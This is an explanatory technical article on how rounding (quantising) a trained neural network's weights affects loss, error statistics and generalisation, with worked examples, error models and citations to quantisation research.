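# How rounding a neural network's weights changes its loss, sharpness and generalisation error

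## What it means to round the weights of a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. A training algorithm sets the weights by running the network on example data, measuring how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and moving each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. The trained weights are usually 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. Rounding, or quantising, the weights means replacing each one with the nearest value from a much smaller set, so that it takes up 8 bits, 4 bits or fewer.

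People round weights to save memory and time. Google says the 31-billion-weight version of its open language model Gemma 4 needs about 69.9 GB of memory at 16 bits per weight, 34.9 GB at 8 bits and 17.5 GB at 4. Storing each weight in fewer bits also makes a language model faster, because it writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and the processor has to fetch the weights again for each. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) write in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* that the rate of this transfer limits such models. Chips can also calculate faster with short numbers. In *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training*, a November 2026 account of how it trains its own models, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reports that a 4-bit format runs up to six times as fast as a 16-bit one on a current Nvidia processor.

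Rounding a weight introduces an error, which is the rounded value minus the original. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a format can represent 3 and 4 but nothing between them, so 3.2 becomes 3 and the rounding error is −0.2. A network has millions or billions of such errors, one per weight, and its user cares about their combined effect on the output.

Many systems also round the activations, the intermediate values that a network computes afresh for each input. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses W4A4 to mean 4-bit weights with 4-bit activations. By the same convention, W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations. The distinction matters when quoting a result, because a W4A4 score includes damage from rounding the activations as well as the weights.

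### Loss and accuracy

A loss is a number that grows as a network's outputs get worse. For a network that assigns probabilities to the possible answers, the usual loss is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. The training loss is the average loss over the examples used in training, and the test loss is the average over examples kept out of training. The test loss estimates the generalisation error, which is the expected loss on new data of the same kind. Accuracy is a cruder measure that gives the share of examples on which the network's top answer is right.

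Rounding can change a network's loss without changing its accuracy. Suppose it lowers the probability of the right answer on some example from 0.9 to 0.6. The cross-entropy loss on that example rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but the right answer is still the most probable one, so accuracy does not change. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues therefore report the damage from rounding as both a rise in validation loss (loss on held-out data that researchers consult during development) and a drop in average accuracy over 12 benchmarks.

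### Grids, steps and clipping

A stored weight can take only a finite set of values, called its grid. On a uniform grid, neighbouring values are a fixed distance apart, called the step size Δ. The computer stores a small integer for each weight and multiplies it by Δ to recover the value. If each integer has b bits, called the bit width, it can take at most 2ᵇ values. Signed integers normally run from −2ᵇ⁻¹ to 2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1, which is −8 to 7 at 4 bits.

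*A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard procedure, which divides the weight by Δ, rounds the result to the nearest integer, replaces any integer outside the range with the nearest one inside it, and multiplies by Δ again. The general version adds an integer offset, the zero-point, which shifts the range while keeping zero exactly on the grid. Engineers can leave the offset out when values are spread roughly evenly around zero, as weights often are.

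Clipping replaces an out-of-range value with the nearest end of the grid. Rounding moves a weight inside the range by at most half a step, but clipping error grows with the weight's distance outside the range. With b = 4 and Δ = 0.25, the grid runs from −2.00 to 1.75 and the rounding error is at most 0.125. A weight of 0.83 is rounded to 0.75, while a weight of 2.60 is clipped to 1.75, an error of more than three steps. At a fixed bit width, widening the range requires a larger Δ, which makes the rounding coarser for every weight inside it. The simplest statistical model treats the rounding errors inside the range as independent and uniformly distributed between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, with variance Δ²/12.

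Different parts of a network can use different step sizes. A scale group is a set of weights that share one scale, and it may be an entire weight matrix, the weights feeding one output, or a short run of neighbouring weights. On an integer grid, the largest magnitude in the group sets the step size, so one outlier makes the grid coarser for all the other weights in the group (Whalen, Ito and Sakamoto, 2026, *KBBQ*). With smaller groups, each outlier affects fewer weights, but more scales must be stored. The NVFP4 format stores one 8-bit scale for every 16 values, so its "4-bit" weights take up (4 × 16 + 8) ÷ 16 = 4.5 bits each.

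NVFP4 also departs from the uniform grid. Its stored elements are 4-bit floating-point numbers, with one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction. Before scaling, the positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so the spacing is 0.5 near zero, then 1, then 2. In an example from *VisionMX* (Cohen, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a weight of 1.40 rounds to 1.50, an error of 0.10, while a weight of 4.90 rounds to 4, an error of −0.90. Values beyond ±6 are clipped to ±6. A formula with a single Δ describes an integer grid. On a floating-point grid, the error grows roughly in proportion to the weight, so such a formula will overstate the errors of some weights and understate those of others.

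### Rounding after training, and training with rounding

Post-training quantisation rounds the weights of a finished network, using little or no further data. Quantisation-aware training includes the rounding in the training. Song and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the software keeps a full-precision master copy of the weights and uses a rounded copy to compute the network's output. It applies each update to the master copy, where changes too small to move a weight to the next grid value can still add up. A rounded weight is a staircase function of the original weight, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training. The common remedy, the straight-through estimator, computes derivatives as if the weights had not been rounded, except for weights that were clipped.

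Both methods are in everyday use. *Gemma 4 QAT models* (Lacombe and Sanseviero, 2026) announced versions of Gemma 4 that Google had trained with simulated rounding. Google says these perform almost identically to the high-precision originals, whereas ordinary post-training quantisation can reduce quality.

In post-training quantisation, we compare one network before and after rounding, and each weight moves by at most half a step unless it is clipped. In quantisation-aware training, we compare networks that were trained differently. Their weights may differ by any amount, and the optimiser has had the chance to find weights that tolerate rounding. *QGen* (AskariHemmat, Jeddi and colleagues, 2024), a study that trained almost 2,000 image classifiers, reports that the network ResNet-18 has a test accuracy of 71.49% on the ImageNet photograph collection at full precision and 73.32% in its 8-bit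 version. The 8-bit network was trained with rounding switched on, so this result does not show that rounding a finished network adds nearly two points of accuracy. Likewise, a drop in performance after rounding a finished network is weak evidence of how well the same format would do if training could adapt to it.

### A smaller gap with a worse test loss

The generalisation gap is the test loss minus the training loss, so it measures how much worse a network does on new data than on the data it learned from. On its own, the gap is a poor guide to whether rounding did harm, though people often take a small gap as a good sign. Suppose rounding raises a network's training loss from 0.10 to 0.25 and its test loss from 0.40 to 0.45. The network now does worse on new data, but the gap has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.20 because the training loss rose more than the test loss.

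AskariHemmat and colleagues observed this pattern with quantisation-aware training. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of tiny labelled photographs with 10 and 100 classes, and averaged each result over 243 training runs.

| Data and precision | Training loss | Test loss | Gap | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32-bit | 0.103 | 0.405 | 0.302 | 88.05% |
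| CIFAR-10, 2-bit | 0.222 | 0.446 | 0.224 | 86.11% |
| CIFAR-100, 32-bit | 0.207 | 1.687 | 1.480 | 63.48% |
| CIFAR-100, 2-bit | 0.676 | 1.537 | 0.859 | 62.11% |

On CIFAR-10, the generalisation gap fell by a quarter, while test loss and accuracy both got worse. On CIFAR-100, test loss improved but accuracy fell. This can happen because cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a network that becomes less confident may have a lower loss even if it classifies fewer images correctly. A claim that low precision "improves generalisation" could refer to the gap, test loss or accuracy, so it should specify which.

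Sharpness is how fast the loss rises when the weights move, and it can be measured in several ways. Sharpness at the original weights helps predict the damage from rounding, and rounding may itself raise or lower sharpness. AskariHemmat and colleagues report that networks trained with rounding sit in flatter regions of the loss than their full-precision counterparts, but this finding doesn't show how rounding changes the sharpness of a network that is already trained.

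### The loss close to the trained weights

To predict the effect of many small errors, researchers replace the loss near the trained weights with a simpler function that has the same slope and the same curvature there. Write w for the list of original weights, e for the list of rounding errors and L for the loss. Then

L(w + e) − L(w) ≈ gᵀe + ½ eᵀHe

Here g is the gradient, the list of slopes: how fast the loss changes as each weight moves alone. The product gᵀe multiplies each slope by the matching error and adds up the results. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which records how those slopes themselves change. An entry on its diagonal gives the curvature of the loss along a single weight. An entry off the diagonal links two weights, and through it their errors can reinforce each other or partly cancel. (Some authors, Cohen and colleagues among them, define the error as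 original minus rounded. That flips the sign of the gradient term and leaves the Hessian term as it was.)

For a network with a billion weights, the Hessian has a billion billion entries, too many to write out in full. A common shortcut uses only its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. In *Q-PACE*, Volkova, Ansaripour and colleagues (2026) assume that the rounding errors in a layer average zero, are uncorrelated and share one variance σ². The layer's expected contribution to the rise in loss is then half the trace of its block of the Hessian, times σ². Because the errors average zero, the gradient term does too, even if the weights are not at a minimum.

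That last point holds for an average over hypothetical errors. Rounding to nearest produces one particular set of errors, so gᵀe has a definite value, and authors treat this term differently. *HeRo-Q* (2026), which presents a low-bit rounding method, drops it because it assumes the trained model has reached a local minimum, where the gradient is zero. Cohen and colleagues also drop it, but they list a negligible gradient contribution among their assumptions. *BARQ* (2026), which presents another low-bit method, keeps the term and bounds everything the formula omits. This remainder is at most a constant times the cube of the length of e, so it shrinks quickly as the errors get smaller, while the gradient term need not shrink as quickly.

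It is safer to keep the gradient term. Halving every rounding error halves this term but quarters the Hessian term, so any remaining slope matters relatively more on a finer grid. The formula applies to both training loss and test loss, each with its own gradient and Hessian. Training pushes the gradient of the training loss towards zero but does not directly constrain the gradient of the test loss. Rounding can therefore lower the test loss by chance, even when it could only have raised the training loss.

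### A model with four weights

These quantities can be calculated by hand for a model that predicts a number from four inputs by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the products. The step size is 0.25. Even a 4-bit grid with that step covers −2.00 to 1.75, so rounding doesn't clip any of the weights.

| | Original weight | Rounded weight | Rounding error | Variance of the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
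| 1 | 0.83 | 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 | −0.08 | 4 |
| 2 | −0.52 | −2 × 0.25 = −0.50 | +0.02 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 | +0.10 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 2 × 0.25 = 0.50 | −0.07 | 0.25 |

All four inputs have mean zero and, to begin with, are uncorrelated. The loss is half the mean squared difference between the prediction and the target, where the half simplifies the algebra. The original weights minimise the training loss, so its gradient is zero there.

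For this loss, the Hessian entry for weights i and j is the average product of inputs i and j. The diagonal entries are therefore the input variances (4, 1, 1 and 0.25), the other entries are zero, and the trace is 6.25. Because the loss is quadratic in the weights, the expansion is exact and the Hessian is the same at every setting of the weights. Rounding this model raises its training loss without changing its curvature, but in a deep network the curvature may change too.

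For an input (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄), rounding changes the model's prediction by −0.08x₁ + 0.02x₂ + 0.10x₃ − 0.07x₄.

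## Choosing the step size and modelling the error of one weight

The four-weight model used a step size of 0.25, for which no reason was given. In a real network, an engineer chooses the range of weights the grid should cover and the number of bits per weight. Together, these choices set the step size, which largely determines how big the rounding errors are.

### From range and bit width to step size

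Suppose a grid has to cover the weights between −α and α with b bits each. The range is 2α wide and the grid has 2ᵇ values, so the step is about 2α/2ᵇ. Authors disagree about the exact divisor. With α = 2 and b = 4, three conventions give three different steps:

- Whalen and colleagues divide the range by 2ᵇ, so Δ = 4/16 = 0.25. This is the grid of the four-weight model, which stops one step short of 2 at its upper end.
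- Salishev and Akhremchik (2025), in *GDNSQ*, a method for training low-bit networks, divide by 2ᵇ − 1, the number of gaps between 2ᵇ values. That gives Δ = 4/15 ≈ 0.267, with a grid value at each end of the range.
- Jonkus (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Weight Discretization in Deep Learning*, a master's thesis, leaves the lowest integer unused so that the grid is symmetric. The integers run from −7 to 7, and Δ = 2/7 ≈ 0.286.

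The mean squared rounding error grows with the square of the step, so it is about 31% larger on the symmetric grid than on the grid with Δ = 0.25. At 8 bits the difference is less than 2%. Two papers that both report "4-bit rounding over the full range" may still use different grids.

The simplest rule for the range, usually called min–max, sets α to the largest magnitude in the scale group. No weight is clipped, but an outlier can enlarge the step and so increase the rounding error expected on the other weights. On the symmetric grid, the four weights of the example need a step of 0.83/7 ≈ 0.119, because the largest of them is 0.83. If a fifth weight of 1.75 joins their group, the step becomes 0.25, and the expected mean squared error on the original four becomes 4.4 times as large.

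Large groups are more likely to contain such a weight. If the weights are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the largest magnitude is typically about 2.0σ in a group of 16 and about 5.0σ in a group of a million. Using one scale for the million weights therefore gives roughly six times the mean squared error of using a separate scale for every 16. Formats such as NVFP4, with groups of 16 weights, and MXFP4, another 4-bit floating-point format, with groups of 32, use small groups to reduce this error.

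Batch normalisation, which many image classifiers use, is another reason to use several scales per layer. It rescales each output channel of a layer by its own factor, and engineers usually merge these factors into the weights before rounding. As Jonkus explains, the merged channels can have very different ranges, and a scale shared by the whole layer has to fit the widest. The narrower channels then use only a few of the available grid values.

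Trained networks also contain larger outliers than a bell curve would produce. In one late layer of the image classifier ResNet-18, the largest weight that Jonkus reports is 3.648, while a distribution fitted to the layer's weights puts about 99.8% of them within ±0.865. A symmetric 4-bit grid that reaches 3.648 has a step of 0.52. Nearly all the weights would then round to five of the grid's fifteen values: 0, ±0.52 and ±1.04.

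### Trading rounding error against clipping error

The alternative is to choose a range that excludes the largest weights, which adds some clipping error but makes the step finer. The table shows this trade-off for Gaussian weights at 4 bits, on a grid from −8Δ to 7Δ with Δ = α/8. All errors are mean squares in units of σ².

| Range | Step size | Error from rounding | Error from clipping | Total |
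|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±4σ | 0.500σ | 0.0208 | 0.00003 | 0.0209 |
| ±3σ | 0.375σ | 0.0117 | 0.0010 | 0.0126 |
| ±2.75σ | 0.344σ | 0.0097 | 0.0021 | 0.0119 |
| ±2.5σ | 0.313σ | 0.0080 | 0.0045 | 0.0124 |
| ±2σ | 0.250σ | 0.0049 | 0.0175 | 0.0224 |

The rounding column is Δ²/12 times the share of weights inside the grid. The clipping column adds one term for each end of the grid. An end that is c standard deviations from zero contributes (1 + c²)Q(c) − c·f(c), where f(c) is the height of the standard bell curve at c and Q(c) is the share of weights beyond that end. The upper end of this grid is one step closer to zero than the lower end, so it contributes more.

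Narrowing the range from ±4σ to ±2.5σ cuts the total error from about 0.021σ² to 0.012σ², even though it clips roughly 2% of the weights. The error stays close to its minimum between ±2.5σ and ±3σ. Below ±2.5σ, clipping soon dominates the error.

The best range depends on the bit width, so a range tuned for 4 bits is a bad choice at 8. Going from 4 to 8 bits divides the rounding error by 256 but reduces the clipping error far less. For ±2.5σ, the clipping error falls only from 0.0045σ² to about 0.0025σ², as the upper end of the grid moves from 2.19σ to 2.48σ. Clipping then accounts for nearly all of the total error at 8 bits, whereas the total error for ±4σ is only 0.00009σ².

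The best range also depends on the shape of the distribution. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the bell curve, so very large values are more common. For Laplace weights with the same σ on the same 4-bit grids, the total error is about 0.026σ² with ±4σ and 0.045σ² with ±2.5σ, so the wider range is better, unlike for bell-curve weights. Published formulas for the Laplace case, which Jonkus summarises, give a best 4-bit range of about ±3.6σ.

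Jonkus minimises the mean absolute error instead of the mean squared error. The best range then clips a share 1/2ᵇ⁺¹ of the weights, which is about 3% at 4 bits and 0.2% at 8 bits, whatever the distribution. Inside the range, the mean absolute rounding error is Δ/4, or α/2ᵇ⁺¹. Widening the range by a small amount h raises this by h/2ᵇ⁺¹ and reduces the error of every clipped weight by h, so the two effects balance at that share. To find the range that clips this share, Jonkus fitted four families of distribution to each of ResNet-18's 21 layers. Every layer had heavier tails than a Gaussian. The best fit was Student's t, a heavy-tailed family, in 16 layers and a generalised Gaussian in the other five.

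At 8 bits, with one scale per layer, the fitted ranges cut the mean absolute error by a factor of 2.31 on average compared with min–max ranges, but they made the network less accurate. ResNet-18 classified 69.86% of ImageNet photographs correctly before rounding, 69.71% with 8-bit weights and min–max ranges, and 67.56% with 8-bit weights and the fitted ranges.

The layer with the weight of 3.648 suggests why. The fitted range clips that weight to 0.865, an error of 2.78, whereas min–max rounding moves no weight in the layer by more than 0.015. The clipped weight's squared error is as large as the total for about 110,000 weights rounded on the min–max grid. Mean absolute error puts little emphasis on such large errors, but a network may depend heavily on its few largest weights. Mean squared error penalises large errors more, but it still treats all weights as equally important to the output,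 which they are not.

### The uniform noise model

Rounding to nearest is deterministic, so a given weight always has the same error on a given grid. The classical model nevertheless treats this error as random, uniformly distributed and independent of the input, as Lipshitz (1992) points out. For a trained network, the randomness has to come from picking a weight at random from a large group, which makes its error unpredictable. The model thus describes the spread of errors over many weights, not the error of a particular weight.

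If every error u between −Δ/2 and Δ/2 is equally likely, the probability density is 1/Δ throughout that interval. Positive and negative errors cancel, so the mean is zero. The variance is the average of u²:

∫ u² (1/Δ) du, from −Δ/2 to Δ/2, = (1/Δ) × (2/3)(Δ/2)³ = Δ²/12

The typical size of an error is the square root of this, about 0.29Δ.

Over a fixed range, one more bit halves the step and so divides the variance by four. Engineers often express this as a signal-to-noise ratio, here the mean square of the weights divided by the mean square of the errors. In decibels, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, a factor of four is 6.02 dB. For weights with mean zero, a range of ±α and a step of 2α/2ᵇ, the ratio is

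σ² ÷ (Δ²/12) = 3 × 4ᵇ × (σ/α)²

With α = 4σ, the signal-to-noise ratio is 48 at 4 bits (16.8 dB) and 12,288 at 8 bits (40.9 dB). Each extra bit adds 6.02 dB only if the range stays the same. Choosing the best range for each bit width widens the range as bits are added, so each bit adds somewhat less. If the step is the range divided by 2ᵇ − 1 rather than 2ᵇ, going from 4 to 5 bits adds 6.3 dB.

In *Adaptive Quantization for Deep Neural Network*, Zhou, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) applied the model to whole layers to decide how many bits each should get. For a layer with N weights ranging from w_min to w_max, each stored in b bits, they estimated the expected sum of squared errors as N(w_max − w_min)²/12 × 4⁻ᵇ. Removing one bit per weight multiplies this sum by four.

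In the four-weight example, the mean squared error is 0.0054, and the model predicts 0.25²/12 = 0.0052. Agreement this close is mostly luck with only four weights. For n independent uniform errors, the standard deviation of the mean square is about 89%/√n of the predicted value, which is 45% for four weights and less than 0.1% for a million.

ResNet-18 is a more serious test of the model, which predicts a mean absolute error of Δ/4. With min–max ranges, Δ is the largest weight in the layer divided by 127. The error Jonkus measured is within 1% of this prediction in 19 of the 21 layers. It is 12% to 13% lower in the first two, probably because they contain many weights much smaller than the step, which round to zero with an error no larger than themselves. This fits Jonkus's finding that the most sharply peaked distributions are in the early part of the network.

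### When the errors are uniform

The oldest justification for the model comes from the communications engineer W. R. Bennett. If the step is small, the distribution of the weights is nearly flat across each cell (the interval of weights that round to the same grid value), so a weight is about equally likely to fall anywhere in its cell. This approximation becomes more accurate as bits are added and less accurate wherever the distribution has a feature narrower than one step.

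The rounding errors can be uniform even if the distribution of the weights isn't flat within each step. Widrow, Kollár and Liu (1996), in *Statistical Theory of Quantization*, describe how to construct the distribution of the errors by cutting the distribution of the weights into strips one step wide, each centred on a grid value, then stacking the strips and adding them up. The errors are uniform if the sum is flat. In a bell curve, the strips to the left of the peak slope upwards and those to the right slope downwards, so the slopes cancel when added.

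The characteristic function measures how flat the sum is. For a distribution symmetric about zero, its value C(t) is the average of cos(tw) over all weights w. At t = 2π/Δ, the cosine goes through one full cycle per step, so it equals 1 for weights on a grid value and −1 for weights halfway between two grid values. The average is zero if the weights are no more concentrated near grid values than near the midpoints. The values of C(t) at higher multiples of 2π/Δ measure finer patterns within the cells.

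Sripad and Snyder (1977), in *A necessary and sufficient condition for quantization errors to be uniform*, proved that the errors are uniform if and only if the characteristic function is zero at every nonzero multiple of 2π/Δ. Widrow's earlier theorems are stricter, requiring the function to be zero everywhere beyond a certain point, but they also guarantee that the errors are uncorrelated with the weights.

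Uniform errors can still be correlated with the weights. If the weights are uniformly distributed between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, they all round to zero, so each error is the weight with its sign reversed. The errors are then uniform with variance exactly Δ²/12, but their correlation with the weights is −1.

No real distribution meets the criterion exactly, but the characteristic function also shows how far off the variance is. Write C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on for its values at 2π/Δ, 4π/Δ, 6π/Δ and so on. Expressing the stacked distribution as a sum of cosines, and averaging the squared error over it, gives

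true variance = (Δ²/12) × [1 − (12/π²)(C₁ − C₂/4 + C₃/9 − …)]

This applies to symmetric weights on a grid that includes zero, without clipping. For Gaussian weights with mean zero, the k-th value is exp(−2π²k²σ²/Δ²), which shrinks very quickly as the step Δ gets smaller.

| Step size | Share of weights that round to zero | True variance ÷ (Δ²/12) | Correlation between error and weight |
|---|---|---|---|
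| Δ = σ | 38% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Δ = 2σ | 68% | 0.99 | −0.03 |
| Δ = 3σ | 87% | 0.86 | −0.28 |
| Δ = 4σ | 95% | 0.65 | −0.61 |

Widrow and colleagues give the rule of thumb that the model works for Gaussian inputs when σ is larger than Δ. Even at Δ = 2σ, where two-thirds of the weights round to zero, the formula overestimates the error variance by only about 1%. At Δ = 4σ, however, the true variance is 0.86σ², 35% below the predicted 1.33σ². At 4 bits, a range of ±4σ gives a step of only 0.5σ, so Gaussian weights with a sensible range never get near that point.

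### Where the model breaks down

Outliers can bring the step to that point. On the symmetric 4-bit grid, a single weight of 28σ in a scale group is enough to make Δ = 4σ for all the others. If Gaussian weights with σ = 0.05 are rounded on a grid with Δ = 0.25, about 99% of them become zero. The mean squared error is 0.0024, close to the mean square of the weights themselves, while the formula gives 0.0052, about twice as much. Because nearly every error pulls its weight to zero, the errors don't cancel out in a sum as the model's noise might, and a sum over these weights loses most of its value.

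Heavy tails make the model less accurate even without an extreme outlier. The characteristic function of a heavy-tailed, sharply peaked distribution falls off slowly, and Widrow and colleagues warn that for most distributions other than the Gaussian the step has to be much smaller than σ. When Δ = σ, the true variance of the rounding error is 5.5% below Δ²/12 for Laplace weights, but differs from it by only a few parts in a billion for Gaussian weights. An error of 5.5% is harmless in most predictions. The greater danger is that heavy tails widen min–max ranges or increase the error from clipping.

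The model does not cover clipping, which always moves a weight towards zero and so produces errors that are strongly correlated with the weights. Rounding and clipping errors can instead be treated separately, as in the table of ranges, by adding Δ²/12 for the share of weights inside the grid to the measured mean square of the clipping errors.

Rounding error depends on the weight even on a fine grid. Inside each cell the error falls by as much as the weight rises, then jumps up by a full step at the boundary, so a plot of error against weight is a sawtooth. The overall correlation averages out to almost zero when the weights spread over many cells, but not when they occupy only one or two. Salishev and Akhremchik describe rounding error as approximately uniform but generally correlated with the value being rounded.

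### Stochastic rounding

In stochastic rounding, the error really is random. The software rounds each weight up or down by chance, with probabilities that make the average error zero. Let p be the weight's fractional position in its cell, here the interval between two neighbouring grid values: p is 0 at the lower value and 1 at the upper. The software rounds up with probability p, which produces an error of (1 − p)Δ, and down with probability 1 − p, which produces an error of −pΔ. The average error is

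p(1 − p)Δ − (1 − p)pΔ = 0

and the variance is

p(1 − p)²Δ² + (1 − p)p²Δ² = p(1 − p)Δ²

The variance is zero for a weight on the grid and reaches its maximum, Δ²/4, for a weight halfway between two grid values. *A Statistical Framework for Low-bitwidth Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2020) gives the same maximum. If the weights are spread evenly across their cells, p(1 − p) averages 1/6, so the mean squared error is Δ²/6, twice that of rounding to nearest.

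The example bears this out. On the grid with Δ = 0.25:

| Weight | Neighbouring grid values | p | Squared error, rounding to nearest | Variance, stochastic rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0.75 and 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.0064 | 0.0136 |
| −0.52 | −0.75 and −0.50 | 0.92 | 0.0004 | 0.0046 |
| 0.15 | 0.00 and 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.0100 | 0.0150 |
| 0.57 | 0.50 and 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.0049 | 0.0126 |
| Mean | | | 0.0054 | 0.0115 |

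Stochastic rounding never has a smaller expected squared error than rounding to nearest, for any weight. Its advantage is that the error of each weight averages zero, whatever the distribution of the weights. On a grid with step 0.25, rounding to nearest always turns a weight of 0.05 into zero. Stochastic rounding turns it into 0.25 one time in five and into zero otherwise, so the average is still 0.05.

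This is most useful when the same quantity is rounded repeatedly. Chen and colleagues round gradients in this way during training, where the random errors can average out over thousands of updates. They too find that each bit removed multiplies the variance by about four. When a finished network is rounded, the errors are drawn only once and cannot average out over repeated roundings, though the errors of many weights may still partly cancel within a sum.

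Stochastic rounding is closely related to dither, the random signal that audio engineers add to a recording before rounding it. Adding a uniform random number between −Δ/2 and Δ/2 to a weight and then rounding to nearest produces each rounded value with the same probability as stochastic rounding. The characteristic function of this random number is zero at every nonzero multiple of 2π/Δ. Characteristic functions multiply when independent quantities are added, so the dithered weight satisfies Sripad and Snyder's criterion however the original weights are distributed.

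### Floating-point grids

On a floating-point grid the step depends on the size of the weight. A format with m fraction bits has 2ᵐ evenly spaced values between any power of two and the next, so between 2ᵏ and 2ᵏ⁺¹ the step is 2ᵏ⁻ᵐ. Within such a band the argument for the uniform grid still works, and the variance is one-twelfth of the local step squared. To see how this depends on the weight, write its magnitude as c × 2ᵏ, with c between 1 and 2. Then

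variance = (2ᵏ⁻ᵐ)²/12 = w² ÷ (12 × c² × 4ᵐ)

The variance is proportional to the square of the weight, apart from the factor c², which varies between 1 and 4 across a band. Whalen and colleagues average over this factor by assuming that c is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, which gives 1/c² a mean of 0.541. With one fraction bit, as in the 4-bit formats, the variance comes to about 0.011w², a typical error of 11% of the weight. With three fraction bits, as in a common 8-bit format, it is 0.0007w², or 2.7%. Each further fraction bit gains 6.02 dB, just as each bit does on an integer grid. Extra exponent bits extend the range of magnitudes and leave the relative error alone. (Whalen and colleagues also build a prediction for whole matrix products on this variance.)

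At 4 bits, an outlier still affects the small weights in its group, even though the error of larger weights scales with their size. In NVFP4, whose positive values run from 0.5 to 6, the spacing stops shrinking below 1. If the scale places the largest weight of a group at 6, every weight smaller than 1/24 of the largest rounds to zero. The symmetric 4-bit integer grid has a higher threshold, 1/14 of the largest weight.

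Integer and floating-point grids also distribute their errors differently. Suppose both grids cover magnitudes up to 6. The integer grid has a step of 0.857 and an error variance of 0.061 everywhere. The floating-point grid has an error variance of 0.021 for magnitudes below 2, 0.083 between 2 and 4, and 0.333 between 4 and 6. Its error variance is therefore lower than the integer grid's for weights smaller than a third of the largest magnitude, and higher for the rest. Which grid has the lower total error depends on the shape of the weights' distribution, because that determines how many weights in the group are small.

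### Checking the model on real weights

A few lines of code can check whether the error model fits a given set of weights, without running the network. The code subtracts each original weight from its rounded value and divides the difference by the step size of the weight's scale group, or by the local step on a floating-point grid. It sets aside any weights outside the range of the grid and records their number and mean squared error. For the remaining weights, it draws a histogram of the scaled errors and computes their mean, variance and correlation with the original weights.

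If the model holds, the histogram is flat between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean and correlation are close to 0, and the variance is close to 1/12 ≈ 0.083. With n weights, chance alone moves the mean by about 0.29/√n, the variance by 0.075/√n and the correlation by 1/√n. For 10,000 weights, these deviations are about 0.003, 0.0007 and 0.01. The four-weight example is too small for this check, since its correlation of −0.63 could easily arise by chance.

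Different failures leave different traces:

| What the scaled errors look like | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Hump around 0, variance well below 0.083, strongly negative correlation | Most of the weights round to zero |
| Narrow spike at exactly 0 on an otherwise flat histogram | Min–max scaling puts the largest weight of each group exactly on the grid |
| Row of evenly spaced spikes | The weights had already been rounded to a finer grid |
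| Triangle from −1 to 1, variance near 0.167 | The software used stochastic rounding |

The spike at zero is harmless, but it is noticeable in small groups. With 16 weights per group, one error in 16 is zero, which lowers the average error variance by about 6%.

Even a small nonzero mean error can matter. If the errors of the weights feeding one output have a nonzero average, and the inputs do too, the output shifts by a similar amount for every example. Jonkus trained 500 small networks to recognise handwritten digits and rounded their weights to 4 bits. The networks whose average outputs shifted most also tended to lose the most accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.71 for min–max ranges and 0.76 for fitted ranges. It is better to compute the mean error for each output separately, because positive and negative means can cancel over a whole layer.

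If the variance of the errors differs from Δ²/12, the measured mean squared error can replace Δ²/12 in later calculations. The check does not test whether the errors of different weights are independent. Jimenez, Wang and Wang, in *White Noise Hypothesis for Uniform Quantization Errors*, found that this independence assumption is far from valid for coarse steps.

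## Predicting how much the loss will rise

Rounding errors of the same size can raise the loss by very different amounts, because the loss is far more sensitive to some weights than to others. To predict the rise, we have to work out how the errors in the weights change a layer's outputs, and how those changes affect the loss.

### From one weight to one output

Each output of a layer is a dot product: the layer multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the products. If rounding changes weight k by eₖ, and the input to that weight is xₖ, the output changes by

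e₁x₁ + e₂x₂ + … + eₙxₙ

Squaring this sum produces squares, such as e₁²x₁², and cross terms, such as 2e₁e₂x₁x₂. In the uniform noise model the errors are independent and average zero, so the cross terms average zero too. The squares cannot cancel. Each eₖ² averages Δ²/12, which leaves

expected squared output error = Δ²/12 × Σ E[xₖ²]

where E[xₖ²] is the mean square of input k over the data, and Σ adds up all the inputs. The inputs may be correlated with each other, as long as the errors are not. The weights matter only through the step size, so a weight of 0.01 contributes as much as a weight of 1 if their inputs are equally large.

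In the four-weight example, the mean squares of the inputs add up to 6.25, and the predicted error is 0.25²/12 × 6.25 = 0.0326. The actual rise in mean squared error is

0.08² × 4 + 0.02² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 + 0.07² × 0.25 = 0.0372

The first weight causes 69% of this because its input has four times the variance, even though the third weight has a larger rounding error. The prediction is an average over all the errors that the noise model allows. With so few weights, the result could easily have been further off, because its standard deviation is 0.020. With 4,096 uncorrelated inputs of equal size, the standard deviation would be only 1.4% of the prediction.

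Rounding the activations as well, as in W4A4, adds a second source of output error. Whalen and colleagues add a matching term for it, equal to the squared step size of the activations divided by 12, times the sum of the squared weights.

### From the output to the loss

In the example, the gradient is zero and the loss is half the mean squared error, so the loss rises by half the output error. The predicted rise is 0.0163, and the actual rise is 0.0186.

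In a deep network, the output of one layer is only an intermediate result, so we need the Hessian to connect it to the loss. With independent errors that average zero, the gradient term gᵀe and the off-diagonal part of ½ eᵀHe both average zero. Each diagonal entry of H multiplies a squared error that averages Δ²/12, so

expected rise in loss ≈ ½ × Δ²/12 × tr(H) = Δ²/24 × tr(H)

If the layers have different step sizes, the predicted rise in loss is the sum of each layer's Δ²/24 times the trace of its block of the Hessian. The same applies to scale groups within a layer.

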